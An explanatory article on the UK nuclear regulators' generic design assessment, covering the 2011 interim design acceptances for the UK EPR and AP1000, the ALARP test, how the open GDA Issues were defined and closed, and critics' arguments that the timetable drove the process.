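# Interim design acceptance in the UK's generic design assessment of reactors

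## What is generic design assessment?

Generic design assessment (GDA) is the process in which the UK's nuclear regulators examine a new reactor design before, and separately from, the licensing of any site for it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses safety and security, and the Environment Agency assesses environmental effects. The regulators call the company that submits the design, usually its vendor, the requesting party. If ONR is satisfied with the design, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation (DAC), a statement that the design is suitable for construction on licensed UK sites, subject to site-specific assessment.

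The first round started in 2007 with four designs. Two dropped out partway through, and in December 2011 ONR gave each of the other two an interim DAC with a list of unresolved safety issues. Developers of frontier AI, and others who have to argue that a hazardous system is safe before all the evidence is in, might like acceptance on such terms. The value of an interim DAC depends on what ONR was judging, what standard it used, and what acceptance allowed the companies to do.

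One of the two designs, the UK EPR, came from the French electricity utility EDF and the French reactor builder AREVA. It is a pressurised water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the core without boiling. Its designers set out to improve on French and German reactors of the 1980s and 1990s. NNB GenCo planned to build two UK EPRs at Hinkley Point in Somerset.

The AP1000, designed by the American company Westinghouse, is also a pressurised water reactor. It relies on passive safety, meaning that gravity, natural circulation and compressed gas move the cooling water in an accident, whereas older designs depend on powered pumps.

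The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, ran its side of GDA until April 2011, when ONR was created as an HSE agency. The early assessment reports therefore carry HSE's name. ONR became an independent statutory corporation in 2014.

### From generic design to permission to build

The regulators developed GDA in response to the government's 2006 Energy Review. According to ONR's guidance for requesting parties, *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), GDA is not mandatory, but ONR expects vendors of new power stations to request it. GDA is the first of two phases, and all the legal permissions are granted in the second, site-specific phase.

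A DAC gives the vendor a commitment but does not entitle anyone to build. In ONR's *Summary of the GDA Issue close‐out assessment of the Electricité de France* (2012), the final report on the UK EPR, the acting chief inspector described the DAC as a promise not to revisit, at the site stage, matters that GDA had covered. The promise has exceptions for significant changes to the safety case, new developments and design changes by a later licensee. It lasts ten years, and a developer could in principle rely on it for a whole fleet of identical reactors.

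In the second phase, a company applies for a nuclear site licence. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2021) explains that, under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may use a site to install or operate a reactor without one. The licence is granted to a named corporate body for specified installations in a defined place. ONR therefore has to assess things that GDA leaves out, such as whether the ground is suitable, whether an emergency plan could work there, and whether the company has the people and management to run a nuclear site.

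The licence conditions normally require the company to get further permission from ONR before it starts nuclear construction, which ONR defines as placing the first structural concrete for buildings with nuclear safety significance. Some groundworks can come earlier. ONR can also set later hold points, which are stages the licensee may not begin without permission. Typical hold points are bringing fuel to the site, loading it into the reactor and starting operation.

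The two phases can overlap, as they did at Hinkley Point. ONR granted NNB GenCo its site licence on 26 November 2012, seventeen days before it signed the DAC for the UK EPR. ONR could do this because it treats a DAC as neither a precondition for a site licence nor a guarantee of one. If GDA is still under way, ONR asks only that the design be far enough along for a DAC to look likely.

### The four steps, and who paid

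In the first round the assessment ran in four steps of increasing detail (ONR went over to three in 2019). The timeline on ONR's *AP1000®* page gives these dates for the Westinghouse design:

| Step | Dates for the AP1000 | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To September 2007 | Preparation |
| 2 | September 2007 to June 2008 | Is the design fundamentally acceptable in the UK? |
| 3 | June 2008 to December 2009 | System design and security; the claims and arguments for safety |
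| 4 | January 2010 to December 2011 | Detailed design; the evidence behind the arguments |

The assessment of the UK EPR, a French design, followed nearly the same schedule. HSE described Step 2 as an overview, which also gave its inspectors time to learn the design and plan later work. Step 3 was a system-level review, which HSE's *Report of the System Design and Security Review of the UK EPR* (2009) covers for this design.

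In practice, the assessment progressed less evenly than the table suggests. HSE did no radiological protection assessment of the AP1000 in Step 2 and started that topic well after most others in Step 3. By the end of Step 3, its inspectors had gone into more detail than Step 2 required, but less than they would have expected by then.

The requesting party pays for all of this. ONR recovers its costs under an agreement that the two make before the assessment begins. ONR's work on the UK EPR had cost about £32 million by the end of 2012. ONR reports that this work included examining more than 4,000 documents, putting over 1,630 formal technical questions to EDF and AREVA, and holding around 600 technical meetings. ONR also hired specialist contractors, but the regulators made every regulatory decision.

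The Environment Agency, which regulates nuclear power stations mainly under the Environmental Permitting Regulations 2010, ran its own assessment in parallel. Environment Agency's *Assessment of candidate nuclear power plant designs* (2013) describes the same two phases, generic design first and then permits for particular sites. The agency's counterpart to the DAC is the Statement of Design Acceptability. A vendor needed a favourable decision from each regulator, but the regulators set up a Joint Programme Office to handle submissions, letters and technical queries for both, which HSE called a "one-stop shop". When an operator later applies for environmental permits, the agency takes its GDA work into account, as Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations* (2022) explains.

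### How ONR judges a design

ONR assesses a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has three layers: claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a designer might claim that the reactor will shut down safely if a main cooling pipe breaks. The argument might be that two separate systems can each shut it down safely and that no single fault disables both. The evidence would be the calculations, test results and reliability data that support the argument. A case can fail at any layer. If test results are missing, the regulator will not be satisfied even when the claim is sound and the argument is good, which is a different problem from a false claim.

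The main document for a reactor design is the pre-construction safety report. Thousands of papers support it, so the requesting party must also keep a master list of everything it has submitted and a second list, called the design reference, of the documents that define the design. ONR required EDF and AREVA to freeze the design reference at a set date, initially the end of 2008. Without the freeze, inspectors could have spent years assessing a design that the designers had since changed.

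ONR assesses designs mainly against its Safety Assessment Principles. The edition in force during the four steps was HSE's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2006). The principles guide inspectors but do not bind designers, so a requesting party may depart from one if it can defend the alternative. ONR notes, however, that a conforming design is easier to accept. Inspectors also drew on International Atomic Energy Agency standards, American and international engineering codes, and exchanges with the French, Finnish and American regulators, who were also assessing the EPR.

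The current version of the principles also contains nine numerical targets, each with an upper and a lower level, according to ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. ONR regards a risk above the upper level as unacceptable. It will not usually press for further improvement if the risk is below the lower level. Between the two, how hard ONR presses depends on the size of the risk and the quality of the safety case.

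Meeting the targets does not by itself satisfy British safety law, which also requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. The court weighed the risk against the sacrifice in money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may decline a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning would reject a measure that costs slightly more than it is worth, but ALARP requires it, and whoever wants to leave a measure out must show gross disproportion.

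A worked example in HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* shows the size of the tilt. It is illustrative, concerns a chemical plant, and uses money values from 2003. An explosion at the plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Its likelihood is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE puts a value on each kind of harm, and the expected benefit of removing the risk altogether is then

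(1/100,000) × 25 × (20 × £1,336,800 + 40 × £207,200 + 100 × £20,500 + 200 × £300) ≈ £9,283.

An ordinary cost-benefit test would justify spending up to about £9,300. HSE multiplies this figure by a disproportion factor, which it thinks is unlikely to exceed 10 in this case, so it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £93,000. At a factor of 10, the company would have to adopt a £50,000 measure that removed the risk, even though it costs more than five times the benefit, but could reject one that cost £500,000.

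The law does not define how much disproportion counts as gross. The best-known figures come from the public inquiry into Sizewell B, an earlier British reactor, where a former head of HSE suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public and around ten for higher ones. ONR repeats these figures but warns that such calculations can never be enough on their own to make an ALARP case, and it will not accept that a company cannot afford a measure as a reason for leaving it out. Most of the time, inspectors ask whether the design follows relevant good practice, meaning the controls that regulators already recognise as sufficient in similar circumstances. Where a design is novel, good practice is only a starting point, and the designer must also explain what more could be done and why it should not be done.

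The argument over the UK EPR roughly followed this pattern. EDF and AREVA considered further improvements and judged them not reasonably practicable. ONR generally accepted their reasoning, and later described the 31 open issues as, in effect, the matters on which it was not yet satisfied with the safety and ALARP arguments.

ONR reached these judgements by sampling. For each technical area, such as structural integrity, human factors or control and instrumentation, the inspectors wrote a plan listing the topics they would examine and the most relevant principles. The sample always included the systems that shut the reactor down, cool it and contain its radioactivity. The 4,000 documents were still only a selection, so ONR's acceptance is partly an inference from what its inspectors read to what they did not, and that inference is only as reliable as the choice of sample. Sampling makes most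 sense where someone else remains responsible for the whole, as is the case here, since the duty to reduce risk rests with the operator and never passes to ONR.

In guidance published before the end of Step 4, ONR said that a "meaningful" assessment required sufficient information in every relevant technical topic. It also acknowledged that the regulators might fail to complete an assessment or might find against a design.

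### Why assess a design on paper

Before GDA, a company would naturally have learned of a regulator's objections to a design while planning a particular station. By then it may have poured concrete and ordered large components. ONR argues that changes are easier while the plant is still a proposal, and that early answers reduce the risk to investors before they commit large sums. A public leaflet from the Environment Agency and its fellow regulators also says that finding problems early avoids costly and slow redesign during construction.

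Early assessment saves money on changes that would have happened anyway, and it also allows the law to require more safety improvements. Under the ALARP test, a measure is required unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its safety benefit, and that cost depends on when someone proposes it. Moving a wall or adding a second water supply may cost little while the plant is still a drawing. Once the building stands, the same change can mean demolition, delay and lost output, and ONR allows lost profit to count as part of the cost. An improvement that the law would have required in 2009 might therefore be grossly disproportionate ten years later, even if its safety benefit is the same. HSE accepts this reasoning for older plant, which owners need not always bring up to modern standards.

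The regulators cannot usefully start assessing a design too early. ONR wants the design to be mature enough that its inspectors do not help to develop it and then have to judge their own ideas. Some evidence is also unavailable at this stage, because manufacturers have not settled the details of their equipment and there is no built plant to test. ONR therefore expected to complete full validation of the safety case only during detailed design, construction and testing. In December 2012 it declared the risks of the UK EPR to be ALARP "for this stage in the design process".

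## What did the interim confirmations of 2011 say, and what could be left open?

On 14 December 2011 Kevin Allars, ONR's director for nuclear new build, signed two letters, one to EDF and AREVA and one to Westinghouse. Each letter came with an interim DAC (iDAC), a one-page certificate with two annexes. Annex 1 identified the documents ONR had assessed. Annex 2 listed the GDA Issues, the safety matters that the companies still had to resolve before ONR would consider a final DAC.

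ONR's *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the UK EPR™ Reactor* (2011) gives its reasoning in three sentences. Issues remained with the safety of the design, but EDF and AREVA had submitted resolution plans setting out the work they would do on each one. Based on these plans, ONR believed that all the issues could be resolved and was "therefore content" to issue the interim certificate. ONR's *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the AP1000® Reactor* (2011) gives Westinghouse the same reasoning, almost word for word. In each case ONR accepted the design, so far as its inspectors had assessed it, together with a forecast that the company could finish the safety case.

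### Which documents ONR accepted

For the UK EPR, ONR cited the design reference as revised in May 2011, a consolidated pre-construction safety report of March 2011, and a master list of submissions dated 18 November 2011.

The AP1000 documents were in a worse state. Westinghouse had frozen the design at 16 September 2010, but the safety report that ONR cited dated from December 2009. *New nuclear reactors* (2011), ONR's summary report on the AP1000 assessment, explains why the dates differ. ONR had rejected Westinghouse's first design reference because it did not define the design well enough. The 2009 safety report had many gaps, which inspectors filled with Westinghouse's answers to their questions. Westinghouse then rewrote the report and submitted an approved version on 30 March 2011, too late for ONR to assess it in Step 4. The design reference also included more than 1,500 proposed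 design changes, many of which Westinghouse had not yet included in its engineering and safety documents.

ONR gave the AP1000 an interim confirmation before it had assessed the current version of the main safety document. It disclosed this in a footnote to Annex 1 and made the missing assessment part of one of the GDA Issues.

### What the certificates allowed

Like a final DAC, an iDAC did not give anyone permission to build. ONR issued both certificates under HSE's *Guidance on the Management of GDA Outcomes* (2010), which states that a DAC has no legal status and describes it as the regulators' expert judgement at the time of issue. An iDAC was valid for ten years, the same as a final DAC. HSE compared this period with the interval between existing nuclear operators' safety reviews of their plants.

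Most importantly for a builder, ONR wrote in the letters that its "current intent" was to withhold consent for safety-related construction of the nuclear island until the requesting party had resolved every listed issue and ONR had provided a final DAC. HSE's definition of the nuclear island includes the main reactor building and auxiliary buildings, such as those for the diesel generators, but excludes sea defences and any cooling water pump houses that are some distance away.

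"Current intent" is weaker than a prohibition, since a regulator can change its intent. ONR probably chose the phrase because consent is a legal decision on a particular company's application, which it could not properly make years ahead. HSE had been firmer in the guidance, where it wrote that it would require a final DAC before it considered consent. In the letters, ONR only told the companies how it meant to use its powers under the site licence.

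An interim DAC limited the further questions a company could face. Under the guidance, it ended the regulators' assessment of the submitted safety case, and only the listed issues stayed open. EDF and AREVA could plan around 31 known issues. The limit was looser for Westinghouse, because one of its 51 issues covered the whole of the rewritten safety report.

The Environment Agency issued its own interim documents on the same day. In its *Interim statement of design acceptability for the AP1000® design* (2011), the agency said it was satisfied that the design was acceptable for environmental permitting on a generic site, subject to two issues that it shared with ONR. One concerned the safety report and its supporting documents, and the other the lessons of the Fukushima accident. The statement was advice under the Environment Act 1995 and did not guarantee a permit for any site. Under HSE's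 guidance, HSE would want safety issues resolved before it considered consent for the nuclear island, but the agency would want environmental issues only "further progressed" by then.

### The two lists

ONR grouped the issues in Annex 2 by technical area, as follows.

| Technical area | UK EPR | AP1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal hazards (fire, flooding, dropped loads) | 4 | 6 |
| Civil engineering | 6 | 4 |
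| Probabilistic safety analysis (estimates of accident frequency) | 0 | 2 |
| Fault studies (how the plant behaves when something fails) | 5 | 8 |
| Control and instrumentation (C&I) | 6 | 10 |
| Electrical systems | 1 | 1 |
| Fuel design | 0 | 3 |
| Reactor chemistry | 2 | 3 |
| Radiation protection | 1 | 1 |
| Mechanical engineering | 0 | 3 |
| Structural integrity | 2 | 6 |
| Human factors | 1 | 1 |
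| Cross-cutting topics | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **31** | **51** |

The totals are a poor measure of how far each design was from acceptance, because the issues differed greatly in size. On the AP1000 list, converting mechanical equipment and steelwork connections to metric units counts as one issue, and so does justifying a novel form of wall and floor made of steel and concrete together. On the UK EPR list, ONR titled one C&I issue "Absence of Adequate C&I Architecture" and used another to request design information on a hard-wired backup to the computerised safety systems. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *EPR and AP1000 pass UK design assessment*, EDF and AREVA had to agree to add this backup to satisfy ONR, which was still waiting for many of the details of how it would work. An interim DAC could therefore be issued before the regulator had seen the full design of a safety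 system.

About twenty of the AP1000 titles contain the words "safety case", "justification" or "substantiation". In these areas ONR mostly objected that Westinghouse had not yet made the argument or supplied the evidence, so it is unclear whether the equipment itself was sound. ONR expected some issues to need only changes to the safety case and others to need changes to the design. It attributed the significant issues in some areas mainly to late information from Westinghouse and unclear safety arguments.

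Both design teams still had to satisfy ONR about diverse protection against frequent faults, the avoidance of fracture in major components, the spent fuel pool, and "smart" instruments, which contain their own software. The teams were separate, so the most likely reason they fell short on the same topics is that British expectations differed from those they had designed to. ONR reported difficulty getting the companies to understand its approach and its safety case requirements.

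### Where the interim option came from

When GDA began, the guidance warned that some technical issues might remain at the end of Step 4 but gave little information on what would happen to them. HSE published a discussion document in May 2009 and settled the matter in the guidance of 23 June 2010, which provided for three outcomes. The regulators would issue a DAC if they were fully content with the safety case, an interim DAC with a list of issues if they were "largely content", and nothing if they were not content.

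HSE was working to finish GDA by mid-2011, a deadline that World Nuclear News' *Last stage of UK reactor licensing* (2011) attributes mainly to national energy security objectives. According to the same report, it became clear about halfway through the process that the companies and regulators could not resolve every technical issue in time.

HSE's nuclear staff disagreed about how to end GDA. *Hinkley C* (Bateman, 2013), a critical article for *The Ecologist*, quotes a May 2010 report by the GDA Process Review Board, which was "surprised and concerned" at the staff's uncertainty about how the process would end. The board had heard two proposals. HSE could extend GDA until the companies had resolved the remaining issues, which would make a time-limited process open-ended, or it could stop in June 2011 as planned and leave unresolved generic issues to site licensing.

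The guidance that HSE published a month later combined parts of both proposals. The main assessment could end on time even if issues remained, but those issues stayed within GDA, and HSE would not consider consent for the nuclear island until they were closed.

In April 2025 ONR (2025) released a copy of this 2010 guidance in answer to a freedom of information request for seven old GDA documents. It declined to supply the other six because the requester could get them from a web archive, which suggests that the 2010 guidance had been hard for the public to find for some years.

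### What Fukushima changed

On 11 March 2011, three months before the deadline, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The site lost nearly all its backup power and then its cooling, and three reactors overheated. Three days after the earthquake, the energy secretary asked Mike Weightman, the chief inspector of nuclear installations, to report on the lessons for Britain. The regulators decided not to draw conclusions from GDA until he had reported, and he published his final report on 11 October.

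The accident explains why the certificates are dated December rather than June, but not why they were interim. In the spring of 2011, Energia.gr's *Japan nuclear review to delay UK reactor approvals* carried a statement from EDF saying the authorities had already announced that they expected work to continue after interim certificates in June. EDF had allowed for this in its plans.

The Fukushima accident also added one issue to each list, which would otherwise have had 30 and 50. ONR's technical reports on Step 4 do not cover the accident, because the companies had made their submissions before it happened. Under the new issue, each company had to show how it would take account of the lessons from Fukushima, including those in Weightman's reports. For the AP1000, the regulators asked for a summary of Westinghouse's internal review, plans of action, and any necessary changes to the design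 and safety documents. The list of issues let ONR bring in new knowledge without restarting the assessment, although this meant accepting each design on the promise of a response to the worst nuclear accident in 25 years.

### How ONR sorted the open matters

Put in order, the rule in the 2010 guidance comes to four questions about any given matter.

1. Does it belong to the generic design? If it does not, it is out of scope, and a future licensee must deal with it.
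2. Is ONR satisfied with the safety case on this point? If so, its promise not to revisit matters at the site stage applies.
3. If ONR is not satisfied, does it need the answer before construction of the nuclear island begins? If the answer can wait, the matter becomes an Assessment Finding, which the designer or a future licensee addresses during detailed design, procurement, construction or commissioning.
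4. If the answer cannot wait, can the company provide it, and does it have a credible plan for doing so? If yes, the matter becomes a GDA Issue. If no, ONR issues no DAC of any kind.

ONR put matters out of scope for several reasons. Some, such as sea walls, would be different at every site. Others depended on evidence that did not exist yet, such as test results for equipment. Others, such as the use of fuel containing plutonium, were irrelevant because nobody in Britain was planning them. For the AP1000, ONR also excluded parts of the detailed design and testing of the control and instrumentation systems, and maintenance work with the main cooling loops partly drained.

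The requesting party had some influence over this boundary because the scope of GDA depends on what it submits. A company might therefore have been tempted to shorten its list of issues by leaving out difficult subjects. To guard against this, HSE would insist on a wider scope if an omission threatened to prevent a meaningful assessment.

Whether a gap is a GDA Issue or an Assessment Finding depends on when it must be resolved. HSE's example of a GDA Issue was a gap in the safety case for nuclear buildings withstanding high winds and earthquakes, because HSE would need to be satisfied on this before construction. Its example of an Assessment Finding was whether the test programme for safety-critical equipment covers the right criteria. Failure of that equipment might be just as dangerous as failure of a wall, but the builder can still change the test programme after pouring the concrete.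 This is a sensible place to draw the line, because the ALARP test requires less once a change would mean demolition.

It also means that a serious matter can be left to a later stage. In the 2010 guidance, HSE defined Assessment Findings as other findings "not considered critical" to the decision to start building the nuclear island. ONR's 2011 summary report repeated this definition and attributed it to that guidance, but added that the findings were "important to safety". The added words are more candid, and critics later used them.

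HSE reserved refusal for a "significant, unacceptable shortfall" in the design or the submissions, and even then the company could propose more work and try again. ONR did not refuse any design in the first round. Two designs dropped out at their vendors' request. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited withdrew its reactor in April 2008, and GE-Hitachi asked in September 2008 for the assessment of its reactor to stop. It is therefore hard to tell from the first round how bad a shortfall had to be for a design to be refused.

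### When was a resolution plan credible?

The guidance required an agreed resolution plan for each issue, in which the company set out the work needed and how long it would take. HSE also had to be content that every issue was "amenable to timely resolution" and that the generic design had no present or anticipated "show-stoppers". ONR's summary report condensed these requirements into one, that ONR accept each plan as "credible" before it could decide on an interim DAC. ONR found all of Westinghouse's plans credible.

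The test was whether the work could succeed, so a company could pass without being about to start it. World Nuclear News reported that EDF and AREVA expected to need about a year, while Westinghouse had officially put its work on hold until it had a British customer. ONR accepted the plans knowing this, since Nuclear Engineering International reported Allars as saying that the Westinghouse budget was frozen. The guidance did not oblige a company to continue, as HSE wrote only of what would follow "if" the requesting party decided to develop its safety case further. The only time limit in the certificate was its ten-year validity.

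This is defensible, because a vendor with no customer had no station to build, so an idle plan put nobody at risk. But a resolution plan's durations depend on the staff, suppliers and standards of the day, so a plan that ONR rightly found credible in 2011 might not have been credible some years later. The certificates did not provide for the regulator to reassess the plans if work stopped.

In July 2011, five months before its decision, ONR published the issues and plans it was relying on, except for the plans on Fukushima, which had to wait for the chief inspector's report.

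### How an issue was written

Each title in Annex 2 is a label for a longer text, which stated the issue and set out one or more numbered actions. The Environment Agency printed one of these texts in full in its interim statement, the one for GI-AP1000-CC-02, the issue about the AP1000 safety report.

The regulators required Westinghouse to complete three actions: submit a safety case that supported the design reference, keep it under control as it developed, and deliver final consolidated documents for any DAC to refer to.

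The first action was to produce an adequate safety report. Westinghouse had to review the March 2011 version against a list of sources, including the known weaknesses of the 2009 version, the regulators' comments on an intermediate draft, and the answers it had agreed during Steps 2 to 4. It then had to either confirm that the March 2011 report was "suitable and sufficient" to substantiate the design or submit a revised one. It also had to put a public version on its website.

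The second action covered document control. Westinghouse could make changes that might affect safety only under agreed arrangements, which had to grade changes by their safety significance. The regulators also listed the evidence they expected, such as independent review of the final documents and proof that Westinghouse had dealt with the reviewers' comments. They asked for a delivery programme that left them enough time for their own assessment.

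Under the third action, Westinghouse had to work the outstanding design changes into all the affected documents. If it wanted to leave some of them to the site-specific phase, it had to identify them, justify the delay and get the regulators' agreement before the end of GDA.

The text is fairly precise about what Westinghouse had to deliver but much less precise about how good it had to be. "Suitable and sufficient" is a matter of judgement, and the issue contains no dates, which belonged in the resolution plan. Each action ends by allowing Westinghouse to complete it "by alternative means" if the regulators agree. This flexibility is useful when nobody yet knows the best solution, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has met the original demand. The third action also allowed Westinghouse to carry some design changes forward by agreement, so a GDA Issue could be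 closed before all the work under it was finished.

In the first action of the issue on document control, the regulators refer to revision 2 of the design reference document in one place and revision 3 in another, while the certificate cites revision 5.

### How companies and the press reported the decision

On 14 December, the regulators announced that they were satisfied with the designers' plans for resolving the remaining issues. AFP's *Britain gives interim OK for French, US nuclear plant plans* (2011) reports them as adding that neither reactor could be built in the UK until those issues had been resolved. ONR's *UK EPR design acceptance*, a later web page, also describes the interim documents as confirming satisfaction with the plans.

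The companies made stronger claims than the regulators. Westinghouse (2011) announced that the regulators clearly believed that the design "will meet" British requirements, and that the remaining work posed no "substantial risk" to final approval. ONR had written that the issues were resolvable, so "will meet" also assumes that Westinghouse would do the work and do it well. Westinghouse disclosed in the same announcement that some of that work would wait until a British utility had chosen its reactor.

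AREVA's press release *UK* (2011) called the decision a "major milestone" for the reactor's "certification". The chairman of AREVA's British company added that the company had already closed out a number of the outstanding issues, but ONR's certificate of the same date lists 31 as unresolved. He may have meant points settled earlier in the assessment, or work that AREVA had finished and ONR had not yet accepted. He also accurately quoted ONR's phrase "largely satisfied", which the trade press repeated.

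Headlines about the decision varied in accuracy. *Nuclear Engineering International* reported that both designs had passed, although its first paragraph explained that the approval was interim and that technical issues stood in the way of construction. Power Magazine's headline, *UK Grants Interim Design Approvals for EPR, AP1000*, was closer to the facts, but the article said the decision established the reactors as acceptable for use in the UK, subject to the remaining issues. Nuclear AMRC, a British manufacturing research centre, described the 82 remaining issues as "a small number". The Engineer's *Two UK nuclear reactor plans receive interim acceptance* gave the total for each design and named some of the technical areas. None of these reports hid the conditions, but a reader who saw only the headlines could easily have taken a conditional judgement for a final one, and the word "acceptance"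 in the certificate's title made that mistake easier.

### Was interim acceptance a convenience?

Bateman argues that GDA failed in its purpose, which was to resolve design problems before anyone committed to a station. She says the government needed a strict timetable to make its case that new reactors would fill a coming gap in electricity supply. By her account, HSE was short of staff, EDF's information was late and often poor, and the regulators met the schedule by moving unresolved issues into other categories. She also quotes a report by John Large, a nuclear engineer, who objected in particular to the use of Assessment Findings. He thought it lacked transparency and that the plant's final safety performance would remain unsettled until well into construction. In his view, the design was so incomplete, especially in fault studies and C&I, that the assessment itself was "incomplete and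 inconclusive".

Much of the factual background is undisputed. *World Nuclear News*, which does not oppose nuclear power, also traced the deadline to energy policy. ONR conceded in its summary report that it had been short of staff in the early stages and had spread them across four designs. The Review Board's account, as Bateman quotes it, shows that the timetable was under discussion when HSE was deciding how to handle unresolved issues.

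Some of her other claims are weaker. Her article opens by claiming that the regulator "issued the licence anyway", but a DAC is not a licence, and a site licence does not by itself allow construction of the reactor to start. She also says the regulators introduced Assessment Findings so that they could issue the final confirmation in December 2012, but HSE had defined the category two and a half years earlier. Large's complaint is mostly about what ONR left until after the final DAC. It is weaker when applied to the 31 GDA Issues, which ONR named publicly and required EDF and AREVA to close before construction of the nuclear island.

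In its summary reports on the UK EPR (ONR, 2011) and the AP1000, ONR had already asked readers not to take the GDA Issues as a "negative regulatory view" and presented them as evidence of an independent and robust process. It also stated in both reports that an interim DAC permitted no additional construction. Allars told the press that ONR would not allow industry to build the reactors until the designers had resolved the issues.

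This reply is a good answer to the suspicion that ONR had lowered its standards for allowing construction, but it does not address the claim about the timetable. The reply and the claim can both be true, because an interim certificate can suit a government's schedule and still leave every safety requirement in place. The long lists count in ONR's favour, since a regulator that wanted only to please the government could have written shorter ones.

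The reply also covers only consent for the nuclear island, and other commitments mattered too. EDF had ordered heavy forgings for the first Hinkley Point reactor from AREVA in July 2011, five months before the interim DAC. In December, the month the certificates were issued, it named a preferred bidder for £100 million of site preparation and announced a deal with AREVA to start work on the main reactor systems in January. None of this broke ONR's conditions, and EDF was risking its own money. But every such contract made a late design change more expensive, which gave both the company and the government more reason to want the remaining issues closed quickly.

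## How were the EPR's 31 issues closed in one year?

EDF and AREVA had expected to take about a year to resolve their 31 GDA Issues, and it took about that long. ONR closed the first on 28 March 2012, fifteen weeks after the interim DAC, and the last on 7 December. It signed the final DAC on 13 December, one day short of a year after the interim one. ONR's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* (2012), released the same day, describes how the regulator closed each issue.

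ONR announced in *Last issue with UK EPR reactor confirmed as closed* that the last issue to close was GI-UKEPR-CC-02, which concerned documents. It required EDF and AREVA to deliver final versions of the safety report, the master list of submissions and the design reference, incorporating every agreed change. This issue could hardly have closed earlier, because work on any of the other thirty might change the documents. The final master list is dated 6 December, one day before ONR closed the issue, so ONR probably relied heavily on earlier versions and on its inspections of how the companies controlled their documents.

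The document issue was therefore still open on 26 November, when ONR granted NNB GenCo the site licence for Hinkley Point C. The licence did not let construction get ahead of the assessment, because NNB GenCo still needed ONR's separate permission to start nuclear construction. In the interim letters, ONR could only state its intent to withhold this permission, but once there was a licensee, it had the legal power to do so.

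### The closure procedure

For each issue, EDF and AREVA sent ONR the documents promised in the resolution plan. Inspectors sampled these documents and put formal questions to the companies. If the answers did not settle a point, ONR wrote a letter setting out where the submission fell short. When the inspectors were satisfied, they had to confirm five things in writing:

1. EDF and AREVA had submitted all the information they had agreed to provide.
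2. ONR had reviewed it.
3. The companies had answered all the technical queries.
4. They had identified all the relevant modifications.
5. The information was an adequate response to the issue.

The confirmation then went to the Assessment Review Group, a panel inside ONR that reviewed and challenged the inspectors' conclusion and made the final decision. ONR added this step to its normal review because the issues were important. ONR wrote to the companies and posted the letter on its website only after the panel agreed.

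ONR originally meant to finish a full assessment report on each issue before closing it. It found that writing, reviewing and publishing a report took some months after the assessment was complete, so it decided to close issues by letter and publish the reports later. Many of the reports therefore appeared after the DAC. ONR published its full report on internal flooding, *GDA Close-out for the EDF and AREVA UK EPR™ Reactor*, in January 2013. The equivalent reports on the spent fuel pool and the lessons of Fukushima followed in March.

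This order mattered little to the companies but much more to outsiders who wanted to check a decision. The letter closing the flooding issue, ONR's *Closure of GDA Issue*, repeats the five confirmations and gives no reasons. Four of the five concern whether the paperwork was complete, and the fifth is a judgement about safety. The summary report gave a page or two of reasoning on most issues, but it came out on the day of the DAC, too late for anyone to question the decision before ONR made it. The panel supplied some of the missing scrutiny, but it was internal, and ONR did not report how often the panel sent an issue back.

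### Effort and design changes

ONR spent about £7.5 million on the close-out, nearly a quarter of its total spending on the UK EPR. This included about £1.1 million on 16 contracts with outside specialists. EDF and AREVA supplied around 450 documents and answered 165 formal technical questions, about a tenth of the documents and questions in the whole assessment. ONR therefore spent more per document than in the earlier steps, which would be expected if the hardest subjects had been left until last.

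Some of the issues were easier to close because much of the work was reviewing documents that had arrived late. EDF and AREVA had sent revised documents on earthquake analysis towards the end of Step 4, and ONR had raised an issue because it had no time left to review them. Some calculations on the fracture of major components had also arrived late.

The companies' customer, NNB GenCo, also worked closely with them throughout the year and helped check that their responses were complete. According to ONR, NNB GenCo's main aim was to get early and positive answers that would support its own schedule for design and contracts at Hinkley Point. The arrangement gave the future operator an early understanding of the safety case, but it also involved a company with a strong interest in speed in the work. Some delivery dates still slipped, and ONR published the revised schedules next to the original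 plans.

The UK EPR's final design reference included 82 design changes made during GDA. EDF and AREVA had identified 12 of them by Step 4, ONR agreed to another 16 during that step, and the remaining 54 came from the close-out. ONR's conclusions mistakenly credit all 82 to the work on the 31 issues. The total is also only a rough measure of how much the design changed, since one change might be a new alarm signal and another an extra storey on a building.

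### Three grounds for closing an issue

ONR closed each issue because it judged the response adequate. In some cases the companies had supplied missing evidence, in others they had changed the design, and in others ONR had agreed a method that a future licensee would apply. The table sorts 24 of the issues by what seems to have counted most. It leaves out the six on control and instrumentation, which had a longer history, and the one on human factors. ONR did not sort the issues this way, and several could go in more than one row.

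| Main ground for closure | Issues | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence supplied | 10 | Verification of protection against internal hazards; debris from burst components; containment under extreme loads; reliability of the civil design code; steam generator tube leaks; electrical systems; hydrogen control; control of radioactivity; radiation shielding; final documents |
| Design changed | 8 | Dropped loads; internal flooding; boron dilution; diverse protection against frequent faults; spent fuel pool; essential support systems; avoidance of fracture; Fukushima lessons |
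| Method agreed for later use | 6 | Design basis for the nuclear island structures; use of the civil design code in the UK; computer modelling of the containment; earthquake analysis; monitoring of the reactor vessel's steel; safety classification |

### Evidence from another reactor

An EPR has four trains of safety equipment, each with its own water, pumps, pipes and power. Any one of them can shut the reactor down safely and cool it afterwards. This protects the plant against a flood, a burst pipe or flying debris only if the damage stays within one train. EDF and AREVA claimed that it would, but during Step 4 they had not completed the studies to verify this. They said they would do so only during the detailed design for a particular site.

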